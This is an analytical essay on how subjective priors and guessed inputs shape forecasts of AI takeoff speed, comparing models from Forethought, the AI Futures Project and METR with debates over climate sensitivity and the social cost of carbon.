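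The best-known dispute is about climate sensitivity, which is how much the planet eventually warms when carbon dioxide doubles. Many researchers used uniform priors for it and described them as ignorant. In *Can we believe in high climate sensitivity?*, Annan and Hargreaves point out that if every value from 0 to 20°C is equally likely, there is a 70% chance of more than 6°C before any data are considered, although the traditional range was 1.5 to 4.5°C. Cutting the upper bound to 10°C still leaves a 40% chance. They also analysed one set of satellite data using priors with upper bounds of 10, 20 and 50°C, and the change of bound alone produced very different upper limits for sensitivity.

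In *Constraining climate forecasts* (2005), Frame, Booth and colleagues proposed making the prior uniform in whatever quantity one wants to estimate. Annan and Hargreaves show that this rule leads to contradictions. Suppose someone measures a quantity $X$ as 2, with a standard error of 0.5. Under the rule, the chance that $X$ is above 3 is 2.3%, but the chance that $X^4$ is above 81 is 7.8%, although these are the same event. A person who believed both figures would pay 97 pence for a bet that returns £1 if $X$ is below 3, and 7 pence for one that returns £1 if $X^4$ is above 81. Together the bets would cost £1.04 and return exactly £1. In the blog post *comment on frame et al* (2006), Annan still credited Frame and colleagues with demonstrating how much the prior can matter when the evidence is weak.

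The choice between $r$ and $1/r$ has a close parallel in this dispute. Climate sensitivity is inversely proportional to the feedback parameter, which measures how much extra heat the planet loses to space for each degree of warming. In their 2020 paper, Annan and Hargreaves applied three priors to the same record of warming since the nineteenth century:

| Prior | Median sensitivity | 5% to 95% range |
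|---|---|---|
| Uniform in sensitivity | 2.1°C | 1.2 to 6.3°C |
| Uniform in the feedback parameter | 1.5°C | 1.0 to 3.1°C |
| Half-Cauchy | 2.0°C | 1.1 to 5.0°C |

Changing which of two related quantities gets the uniform prior can double the upper limit, even with more than a century of temperature records to correct the prior.

### Remedies from climate science

The half-Cauchy prior in the last row is one proposed remedy. It has a long tail, so it doesn't rule out high values in advance, and if a quantity has this distribution, so does its inverse. Annan and Hargreaves say that the choice of prior is always subjective and that there may be better priors.

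If $r$ has a log-uniform distribution, so does $1/r$, so Forethought's 58% is the same whichever one uses. Salvador Pueyo recommended the log-uniform distribution for climate sensitivity as the only one that properly represents having no information, partly because it stays the same when the units change. In *solution to paradox of climate* (2011), Annan disliked the idea that there is a unique way to represent ignorance, but thought Pueyo had given decent arguments for anyone who accepts that idea.

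The argument from units doesn't apply to $r$, which is a ratio with no units. A log-uniform distribution also needs bounds, because without them it spreads probability over an infinite range and gives no answer. The answer then depends on where the bounds are set. Forethought's choice is therefore better than a uniform distribution, but it replaces an arbitrary scale with arbitrary bounds.

Another remedy is to stop assuming ignorance and use what experts believed before the data came in. Annan and Hargreaves combined a survey of climate experts with satellite data published a decade later, and got a range of 1.2 to 3.6°C. When they exaggerated the tails of the expert prior until it gave a 15% chance of more than 6°C, the range widened only to 1.3 to 4.2°C. This is reassuring because it was largely the satellite data that constrained the range. Takeoff modellers already use expert judgement,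 but they have nothing equivalent to the satellite data, so exaggerating the tails of their priors would exaggerate the tails of their forecasts.

Curry (2011), in *Probabilistic(?) estimates of climate sensitivity*, thought that too little was known about the climate to justify any precise distribution. Curry preferred methods such as Dempster–Shafer theory, which can assign support to a whole interval without dividing it among the values inside. Each claim then gets a lower and an upper limit on its probability instead of a single value. If a modeller will say only that $r$ is between 0.4 and 3.6, the limits for "$r$ is above 1" are 0% and 100%. Those limits accurately reflect what the modeller is willing to say, but they are no use for planning. The method becomes more useful when people can defend some narrower intervals, but for $r$ they would have to defend them with the same judgements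 that now go into the prior.

### Inputs that rise and fall together

Modellers must also specify whether a high value of one input makes a high value of another more likely. Forethought draws $r$ and $p$ independently, although $p$ is $\lambda\alpha$ and $r$ is $\lambda\alpha/\beta$, so both depend on how well the work of extra researchers adds up ($\lambda$) and the weight of labour ($\alpha$).

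The chance that progress accelerates depends only on $r$, so it is 58% however $r$ and $p$ are related. The chance of a very sharp acceleration depends on both. One example is an acceleration in which each doubling of software initially takes at most 81% as long as the one before, as happens when $r$ is 2 and $p$ is 0.6, the top of Forethought's range for $p$. With the same ranges for both inputs, this happens about 4% of the time if $r$ and $p$ are drawn independently, about 15% of the time if the highest $p$ always comes with the highest $r$, and never if the highest $p$ always comes with the lowest $r$.

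Forethought defends drawing $r$ directly, rather than drawing $\beta$ (how quickly ideas get harder to find) and calculating $r$ from it. It argues that the best evidence is about $r$ itself, because $r$ is a ratio that can be estimated from past growth rates. Under this approach, if the evidence puts $r$ at 2 and the simulation draws a high $p$, then $\beta$ must be high as well. Forethought tentatively considers this appropriate, and expects its results to depend much more on the input values than on how it samples them.

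This is a good answer for $\lambda$ but not for $\alpha$. When labour and compute have grown together, we can estimate $\lambda/\beta$ from the growth rates, and multiplying it by $\alpha$ gives the returns to labour alone. Someone who believes that labour has a high weight should therefore expect both $r$ and $p$ to be high. Linking the two would make the fastest explosions more common than in Forethought's simulation. It would also make slowdowns gentler, because a low $r$ would tend to come with a low $p$. It would have less effect on the chance of three years of progress in one year, which depends heavily on the initial speed-up.

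The AI Futures Model links some of its inputs. The forecasters specified correlations between how quickly AI improves at coding and at research taste, and some parameters affect progress both before and after full automation. As a result, early arrival and fast takeoff tend to occur in the same simulations. With Lifland's December 2025 parameters, 17% of all simulations had feedback from taste alone that was at least as strong as in the AI 2027 scenario. The share was 35% among simulations in which a superhuman coder arrived in 2027.

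Kokotajlo wasn't sure that the model was right to correlate early arrival with fast takeoff. If full automation comes late, companies will have accumulated vast amounts of compute by then, and the first methods to work may use it very inefficiently. That would leave a lot of room for rapid improvement, so late arrival could also go with fast takeoff. The forecasters therefore disagree about the sign of the correlation. In the model, learning that a superhuman coder arrived early doubles the probability of strong feedback.

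Climate researchers face a milder version of this problem. Marvel and Webb (2025), in *Towards robust community assessments of the Earth's climate sensitivity*, used evidence from the last ice age to estimate both the feedback parameter and how much it changes with temperature. The evidence constrains only combinations of the two. Uniform priors on both put substantial probability on combinations that most scientists would not find credible, including some in which carbon dioxide cools the planet. A realistic prior on either parameter narrowed the estimates of both. Determining $\alpha$ would similarly narrow the estimates of $r$ and $p$ together in takeoff models.

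### Adjustments made after the simulation

The AI Futures Project's forecasters don't treat their simulations as final. Each adjusts the results to allow for what the model leaves out.

In December 2025, Lifland moved the median timeline back from late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly because of possible mistakes in the model and shortages of training data. For takeoff, Lifland went the other way:

| Time from Automated Coder to superintelligence | Model with Lifland's parameters | Lifland's adjusted view |
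|---|---|---|
| Less than 1 year | 26% | 30% |
| 1 to 3 years | 17% | 30% |
| More than 3 years | 57% | 40% |

Lifland's main reasons for expecting a faster takeoff than the model predicts were that AI would also automate the design and production of hardware, and that companies with abundant AI labour could switch to research that needs less compute. The model includes neither effect. Lifland thought that unknown mistakes probably pointed towards a slower takeoff, but judged these two considerations stronger.

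Lifland had some evidence that such corrections help. A similar intuitive correction had moved the earlier AI 2027 model's forecast for a superhuman coder from December 2028 to 2030, and by late 2025 the later date looked more accurate. But this is a single case about timelines, and nobody has a track record of correcting takeoff forecasts.

In August 2026, Brendan Halstead set explicit limits on simulated takeoff length, the time from the Automated Coder to an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. For each simulation, Halstead drew a maximum at random from four equally likely options: two years, five years, ten years and no maximum. Halstead shortened any longer takeoff to that maximum. The cap accounts for automated hardware research and production, which Halstead thought would make takeoffs of five years or more quite unlikely. Halstead also gave each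 simulation a 25% chance of a six-month minimum, to allow for unknown steps that must happen in sequence.

A takeoff of more than ten years is possible only if there is no maximum, so its probability falls by three-quarters. The probability of more than five years falls by half, and the probabilities of more than two years and of less than six months each fall by a quarter. If the model gave a 40% chance of more than five years, the adjusted forecast gives 20%, regardless of why the simulated takeoffs were slow. A cap that reduces the probability of slow takeoff this much is itself a prior on how much automated hardware production would shorten takeoff, a quantity for which there is no data.

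Halstead's rules at least let a reader replace the four options with others and see what changes. Kokotajlo "just eyeballed" his adjusted takeoff distribution in December 2025, shifting some probability from the slow end to the fast end. It may be just as accurate, but its assumptions are much harder to examine separately.

Modelers can also adjust a distribution to fit an observation. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach interactive model* estimates how much compute it would take to train transformative AI. One of its inputs came from an internal poll, and Epoch AI called that input perhaps the most subjective of all. But Epoch AI also adjusted the resulting distribution because training runs of about $10^{25}$ FLOP had not produced transformative AI. This adjustment would be much the same whoever made it, because it is based on an observed result.

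Takeoff modellers can make a few corrections of this kind. For example, METR's estimate for Anthropic makes the bottom of Forethought's range for the initial speed-up look too low. Removing everything below 3x and leaving the rest as it was raises the median from 8x to about 10x. No comparable observation yet justifies removing either end of the range for $r$.

### Testing and reporting the effect of the prior

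Because priors are subjective, statisticians who use them have a standard practice of showing how much the result changes when the prior changes. *Lectures on Statistics in Theory* (2018) notes that Bayesian statisticians widely recommend this, including those who disagree about what a prior is. *Topics in statistical data analysis for high-energy physics* (2010) suggests trying priors of several widths and shapes. It also describes the result as an "if-then" statement, so a physicist can propose a prior without being certain of it.

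The most informative test for $r$ is to change the median, because reasonable changes to Forethought's own steps shift it substantially. Using the high estimate of what extra capability is worth gives a median of 1.5, and deducting two-thirds for scarce compute, as Ho and Whitfill's figures suggest, gives 0.5. With the same spread around each median, the chance that progress accelerates is 68% in the first case and 18% in the second. Readers would learn more from seeing both results beside the "about 60%" estimate than from seeing that estimate to another decimal place.

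Different shapes matter most for extreme outcomes. The distributions below all have a median of 1.2:

| Distribution of $r$ | Chance that $r$ is above 1 | Chance that $r$ is above 3.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Log-uniform, 0.4 to 3.6 | 58% | 0% |
| Lognormal, with a 90% chance of 0.4 to 3.6 | 61% | 5% |
| Half-Cauchy | 56% | 20% |

Forethought's hard bounds are difficult to defend, since they allow an $r$ of 3.5 but rule out 3.7. The half-Cauchy probably gives high values too much weight, with about a 10% chance that $r$ is above 7, roughly twice the highest estimate for any kind of software. A lognormal seems a reasonable compromise and is no harder to use. Forethought acknowledges that its model underestimates both tails, though it gives a different reason. The model assumes smooth progress, so it leaves out radical new methods and the possibility that current ones stop working soon after ASARA.

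One of Forethought's variants simulates a gradual run-up to ASARA, with $r$ between 0.57 and 5.1 and a more distant ceiling. These changes raise the chance that $r$ starts above 1 from 58% to 74%. The chance of three years of progress in one year rises only from 57% to 59%, while the chance of ten years in one year rises from 18% to 32%. Forethought's claim that three years in one is likely is therefore fairly robust to these changes, more so than its claim that ten years in one is unlikely.

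Kwa's model uses triangular distributions, which give very little probability to values near the ends of a range. This affects one of its two most influential inputs, the efficiency gain needed to take AI from automating 50% of research tasks to automating 73%. Kwa's range for this gain is about 4.5-fold to 67-fold, and the median date for 99% automation reaches 2036 only if the gain is above 37-fold. A triangular distribution that peaks in the middle of the range (on a logarithmic scale) gives about a 10% chance of a gain that large, while a log-uniform distribution over the same range gives 22%. Kwa's colleague David Rein would start the range at about 8-fold, which raises the triangular distribution's figure to 16%.

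METR published a sensitivity analysis for this model, showing how the median date changes with each input while the others are sampled as usual. This shows which inputs matter, but the analysis adjusts only one at a time and keeps the shapes of the distributions fixed. Kwa notes that dates after 2036 would need both slow automation and steeply diminishing returns. Independent draws rarely produce that combination, so if the two tend to occur together, the model underestimates the probability of late dates.

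Marvel and Webb recommend that future climate assessments ask experts for their priors openly and average the results of several models, giving more weight to those that fit the evidence better. The AI Futures Project already does part of this. Its three forecasters publish separate parameters, and each combines forecasts based on time horizon, coding uplift and revenue. But they choose the weights by judgement, and weighting by fit to past data would be a poor substitute, because curves that fit the past equally well can give forecasts that differ by years. Until evidence can show which models are more accurate, publishing their forecasts side by side is more informative than publishing only an average.

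## Whether guessed inputs are defensible

A modeller who has no data for an input can guess its value, leave it out or give up on the model. Leaving it out is also a guess, usually that the input has no effect. Critics and defenders of takeoff models mostly agree on this, but they disagree about whether putting the guesses into a detailed simulation improves forecasts or only makes them seem more accurate.

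### The case for writing guesses down

Lifland defends the AI Futures Project's approach by arguing that forecasting when AI will reach human level is important, and that a forecast that accounts for every significant factor needs intuitive estimates of several parameters. He argues that publishing the model despite these estimates helps the public understand the subject and makes the forecasters' reasoning clearer than a vague justification would.

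The main benefit of stating guessed inputs explicitly is that other people can find the guess they disagree with and replace it. Forethought published each step of its estimate of $r$, so readers can change a step they doubt and recalculate the result. The AI Futures Project's website lets visitors enter their own parameters. A forecaster who says only that takeoff will probably be fast has made similar guesses, but nobody else can tell what they were.

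### Borrowed authority

titotal, who also criticised the curves in AI 2027, doesn't object to rough models as an intellectual exercise. The objection is to presenting them as rigorous research, attaching them to a gripping story and promoting them to a huge audience, some of whom then make life decisions based on them. Almost a million people visited the AI 2027 website in its first few weeks.

One of titotal's examples concerns RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning engineering tasks. The AI 2027 forecasters fitted an S-shaped curve to AI scores on RE-Bench, and it gave an 80% chance that AI would match the best human between early 2026 and early 2027. But their simulation didn't use this result. Each forecaster entered a range by hand, and Lifland's ran from September 2025 to January 2031. Lifland said that the curve had informed these ranges, and the forecasters later agreed that RE-Bench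 perhaps didn't belong in the model. A reader who saw the curve could easily have thought that the ranges were calculated from the data, when they were personal judgements.

The simulation didn't produce the date in the title either. In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland says the story's timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when the team began writing in 2024. They worked on the timelines and takeoff forecasts later, when moving the story by a year would have meant a lot of rewriting. The takeoff forecast influenced the spacing of the milestones, but otherwise the team mainly used the two forecasts to explain its reasoning. Explaining a view after reaching it is fine, but readers who think a simulation produced the date will trust the date more than they should.

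Peter Johnson, another critic, wanted the forecasters to begin with the assumptions that largely determine the result, and to publish tests of how the result changes without them. Lifland agreed that more tests would be better in an ideal world, but said they would have taken much longer and probably led to similar conclusions about whether 2027 was plausible. I think Johnson is right, because readers can't usefully inspect a model with dozens of guesses unless someone tells them which ones matter.

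titotal's own advice is to make plans that work under extreme uncertainty about AI. Defenders of the forecasts reply by asking which better model people should use. The advice is sensible, but it doesn't remove the need for forecasts altogether. Preparing for a takeoff that lasts a few months is expensive, and anyone deciding whether to pay for it needs some idea of how likely such a takeoff is.

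### Climate models and intelligence analysis

Johnson objected to the forecasters' use of facts about human skills as evidence about AI. He compared it to climate researchers predicting that the effect of carbon would at least double in 2028, and perhaps become infinite, because something similar might be happening on Jupiter. Lifland replied that climate change is easier to model from data, and that even climate forecasters seem to disagree about parameters for qualitative reasons. He added that intelligence analysts and skilled forecasters routinely make intuitive estimates, and that these are often useful.

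The comparison with intelligence analysis is only partly convincing. Another participant in the discussion objected that intuition is only as reliable as the process that produced it, and that people who forecast radically new events get little feedback. Forecasters who answer hundreds of questions about elections and wars find out which answers were wrong, but nobody has yet found out whether a guess about superhuman research taste was.

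The same participant suggested that someone with no reason to prefer a median of 40 to one of 50 should report the whole range from 40 to 50. This still allows some values to be ruled out. Applying this approach to the plausible medians for $r$ would turn Forethought's "about 60%" chance of acceleration into a range of 18% to 68%. A reader objected that a range like this is not a probability. Someone who has to make a decision may indeed need to pick a number from the range, but they will at least know that the evidence doesn't favor it over the others.

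Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) conclude in the RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* that AI forecasting lacks a record of resolved forecasts and independent checks of its influential models. They want outsiders to criticise takeoff models as rigorously as they would climate or macroeconomic models. These critics would catch mistakes like the ones titotal found, but they couldn't check a parameter that describes an AI workforce nobody has built.

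### An older dispute in economics

Economists had much the same argument about models that combine the climate with the economy. Governments use these models to estimate the social cost of carbon, which is the harm done by emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide. In 2013 the economist Robert Pindyck argued that the models were nearly useless for policy. He said that some inputs, such as the discount rate, which sets how much less a future loss counts than a present one, were arbitrary but had enormous effects on the results. He also said that the formulas for economic damage had no real basis in theory or data, and that the models gave a false impression of knowledge and precision.

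The economist Martin Weitzman compared two formulas for the economic damage from global warming. Both imply a loss of about 1% of economic output at 2°C of warming, but at 6°C one implies a loss of 8% and the other 50%. Experience of mild warming can't show which formula is right, just as past time horizons can't show which curve AI will follow.

Economists who defended the models replied that regulators need some number, and that a model at least exposes the assumptions behind that number. Giving no number can amount to using zero. In 2007 a US appeals court rejected fuel-economy standards because the government had assigned no value to cutting carbon emissions.

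Pindyck accepted that policy needs a number, but he surveyed experts to get one instead of using arbitrary damage formulas. Most groups of experts gave answers that implied a social cost of carbon above $200 a tonne. The figure fell to between $80 and $100 when he removed outliers and kept only the more confident experts, so the result depended on whose judgement he counted.

Takeoff modellers can use only part of the economists' defence. They do not have to produce a single figure, as a regulator does under a cost-benefit rule, so they can report a wide range or several incompatible models. The argument that explicit assumptions are easier to criticise applies equally well to both fields.

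### Eight parameters instead of 33

Kwa's simpler model for METR is an attempt to depend on fewer guesses. Kwa wrote it in about 15 hours, reasoning that a complex model can be more accurate but is also harder to understand, more sensitive to its assumptions and more likely to overfit. The core of the model is two equations:

$$\dot{S} = \left(\frac{L}{1-f}\right)^{\alpha} C^{\,\zeta}\, S^{1-\beta}, \qquad f = \frac{1}{1 + \left(\dfrac{E}{CS}\right)^{v}}$$

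As before, $S$ is software, $C$ is compute and $\beta$ measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Here $L$ is human labour only, and $\alpha$ and $\zeta$ (zeta) are the exponents on labour and compute. The share of research tasks that AI has automated, $f$, reaches a half when effective compute, $CS$, equals $E$, and $v$ sets how quickly $f$ rises.

People do only the tasks that AI can't. When AI has automated half the tasks, each remaining task gets twice as much human labour, and at 99% each gets 100 times as much. But labour has a small exponent, about 0.21 in the middle of Kwa's ranges, so even the hundredfold increase makes research only about 2.6 times as fast. Compute contributes more to the growth of research output. Kwa assumes compute grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029 and more slowly after that.

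The model leaves out time horizons and doesn't treat research taste separately. It also assumes that AI never automates all of the work, and that progress on one task can't make up for a lack of progress on another. Several of these choices are deliberately conservative, yet the median date for 99% automation is 2032. Kwa concludes that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or people deliberately slow it down.

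However, the simplification rules out a software intelligence explosion across Kwa's parameter ranges. If human labour and compute stay constant, a 1% improvement in software raises the productivity of human labour by at most $v$ per cent, so progress can accelerate only if $v\alpha$ is greater than $\beta$. In Kwa's ranges, $v\alpha$ is at most 0.23 and $\beta$ is at least 0.3. Kwa says the model is for predicting when automation arrives, not how takeoff goes, but someone who chose it because it contains fewer guesses would also be accepting a strong assumption about takeoff.

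The remaining inputs, including $\beta$, the exponents on labour and compute, and $v$, are still guesses. Companies could measure $v$ by recording how much work AI takes over each year. Anthropic reported that the share of its research that AI completes with little supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. At Kwa's growth rates, even the fastest $v$ in the range would have raised that share to only about 2%. The comparison is loose, because Anthropic rated its own tasks and its category is narrower than Kwa's $f$, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the range is too slow.

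### Four revisions in 19 months

The AI Futures Project has revised its takeoff estimates several times. The table shows how long each doubling of research speed takes compared with the one before, once AI does all the research and assuming compute stays constant. The last two rows count only gains from better research taste, and the August figure keeps Lifland's other parameters at their December values.

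| Date | Each doubling takes | Ten doublings take | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 (AI 2027) | 0.7 times as long as the last | 3.2 times as long as the first | A guess at how long humans would need to reach one milestone |
| December 2025 | 1.2 times | 26 times | How fast AI improved at other skills |
| August 2026 | 1.07 times | 14 times | Higher estimates for taste, after an unpublished evaluation |

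The median forecast went from acceleration to slowdown between April and December 2025, even though nobody observed a takeoff in that time. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project also added retraining time to the model, which slowed the modeled takeoff somewhat. The idea came from the group's work on a policy plan, not from new data about AI.

The forecasters said in December 2025 that better modelling had changed their views more than new evidence had. They traced a five-year delay in the median date for a superhuman coder to four changes:

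- A smaller effect of AI help before full automation of coding added about two years.
- Slower projected growth in compute and staff added about one.
- Treating experiment compute as an input added about one.
- New parameter values added about one, including 0.6 years because AI had improved more slowly than they predicted.

Some of this was plainly learning. The old model accidentally assumed that software progress never gets harder, so AI that doubled the speed of research would double the growth rate of software forever. The forecasters hadn't noticed this until they rebuilt the model. This favours explicit models, because an assumption like that is much harder to find in someone's intuition.

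New data mattered more in 2026. In April, the AI Futures Project moved its median forecasts about a year and a half earlier, mostly because coding agents had improved faster than expected. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) said in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their modelling and evidence had improved and that they felt somewhat more confident.

METR then published its assessment of Anthropic. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) use it in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* to calculate that AI had sped up progress 1.7-fold. Even Kokotajlo, whose August forecast was the most aggressive, had put the chance of so large a speed-up by November below 4%. All the forecasters now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows development. They put the chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35% to 65%.

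A 4% event can happen to a good forecaster, but this was the second large surprise in a year. The first had gone the other way, when the December 2025 model gave only a 9% chance that a superhuman coder would arrive by the earlier model's median date. The simulations' ranges were probably too narrow because the simulations vary the inputs but keep the equations fixed, which leaves out the possibility that the equations are wrong.

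The AI Futures Project told a reader that a year of new data should on average reduce its uncertainty about the Automated Coder, "or else we're messing something up". It added that uncertainty could easily rise, especially if the date appeared to slip. Checking whether uncertainty shrinks is a fair test for arrival dates, which the forecasters can soon compare with events, but it is much harder to apply to takeoff because no comparable observations arrive each year.

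The revisions don't show whether models or intuition make better forecasts. In December 2025, Kokotajlo felt that events would run a year or two behind AI 2027, but he mostly deferred to the model, which predicted slower progress. Lifland had overruled the earlier model in favour of a later date for a superhuman coder, and in August 2026 he still thought the later date looked better. If a superhuman AI researcher does arrive in 2027, Kokotajlo should have relied more on his intuition and Lifland less on his.

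To use METR's estimate, the forecasters kept only the simulations that matched a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026, which gave a median date of February 2027 for a superhuman AI researcher. When they also required a 1.2-fold speed-up in May, the date moved later again. Filtering is a sensible way to learn from new data, and it requires an explicit model. But when fewer than one simulation in 25 passes the filter, the new forecast comes from an unlikely part of the original distributions, where the guesses had received the least attention. The forecasters also looked for the reasons their model had been wrong but reached no firm conclusions.

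They therefore added several simpler extrapolations. One extends the recent improvement in AI research taste in a straight line and gives a superhuman AI researcher by July or September 2027, depending on how parameter uncertainty is handled. Extending employees' own estimates of how much AI helps them gives mid-2028, and extending Anthropic's record of task automation gives late 2027. These results are fairly close together, but all three depend on a recent trend continuing, and much of the evidence comes from one company.

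The question of whether AI 2027 was too fast or too slow has no single answer. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measured progress was at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and a July update raised this to about 75%. By November, the acceleration caused by AI was five months ahead of the scenario. That same month, Naam (2026) compared the scenario with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. At an 80% success rate, the scenario's tasks were more than 100 times as long as those AI completed at either company. AI can evidently speed up research a great deal without doing very long tasks alone, which the scenario didn't lead readers to expect.

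### What the new data changed about takeoff

In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) takes the assessment as strong evidence that full automation will come sooner, but only moderate evidence that progress will then accelerate to superintelligence. The second conclusion depends on every link in the feedback loop.

In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) objects to a later step, from a superhuman AI researcher to an AI that matches top experts at almost everything. The AI Futures Model treats this step as more AI research. People who expect a slower path often think AI will first need data from fields outside AI research, which may be slow to collect. Tadepalli argues that METR's findings shouldn't change their minds about this step, because METR measured only the automation of AI research.

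Tadepalli's point is correct, and it illustrates the best use of a detailed model. Because the forecasters wrote down each step, Tadepalli could accept their evidence for one and reject their treatment of the next. Revisions to the forecasts for the stages up to a superhuman AI researcher increasingly reflect measurements. Forecasts for later stages still depend on the same kinds of guesses as in April 2025, and another change of method could change them substantially.

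### What a user can take from a guessed model

A model can show which inputs matter most, but the ranking depends on the outcome it forecasts. In Kwa's model, the weight of labour barely affects when AI automates 99% of research, because labour and compute both grow quickly. In Forethought's model, compute is constant and halving the weight of labour halves $r$, which would turn the median forecast from acceleration to slowdown. A ranking of inputs is therefore safe to use only for the outcome and ranges that the modeller tested.

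A conclusion deserves more trust if it holds under different equations as well as different inputs. Kwa's model and the AI Futures Model both predict that AI will do nearly all AI research by the mid-2030s unless progress stalls, although Kwa's leaves out research taste and accelerating time horizons. The two aren't independent, since Kwa based the simpler model on the AI Futures Model and took parameters from existing forecasts. But their agreement shows that the prediction doesn't require the more speculative parts of the AI Futures Model. There is no such agreement on whether software progress would accelerate after full automation if compute were held constant. Forethought's median implies that it would, Lifland's implies that it wouldn't, and Kwa's equations don't allow it.

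Sarma and colleagues recommend using forecasts to choose which scenarios to prepare for, just as defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is. They also suggest deciding in advance what would trigger a change of plan, such as AI completing several-week software projects on its own or automating more than half of AI research. Such triggers can be useful even if every estimate of $r$ is wrong.

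Forecasters can show how a decision changes the outcome by running a takeoff model on the same inputs with and without a policy, such as a limit on compute for AI development. Errors that affect both runs equally cancel out, leaving those that change the policy's estimated effect. For a compute limit, the most important of these is an error in how easily research labour can replace compute, because the limit would slow progress much less if AI researchers could manage without large experiments.
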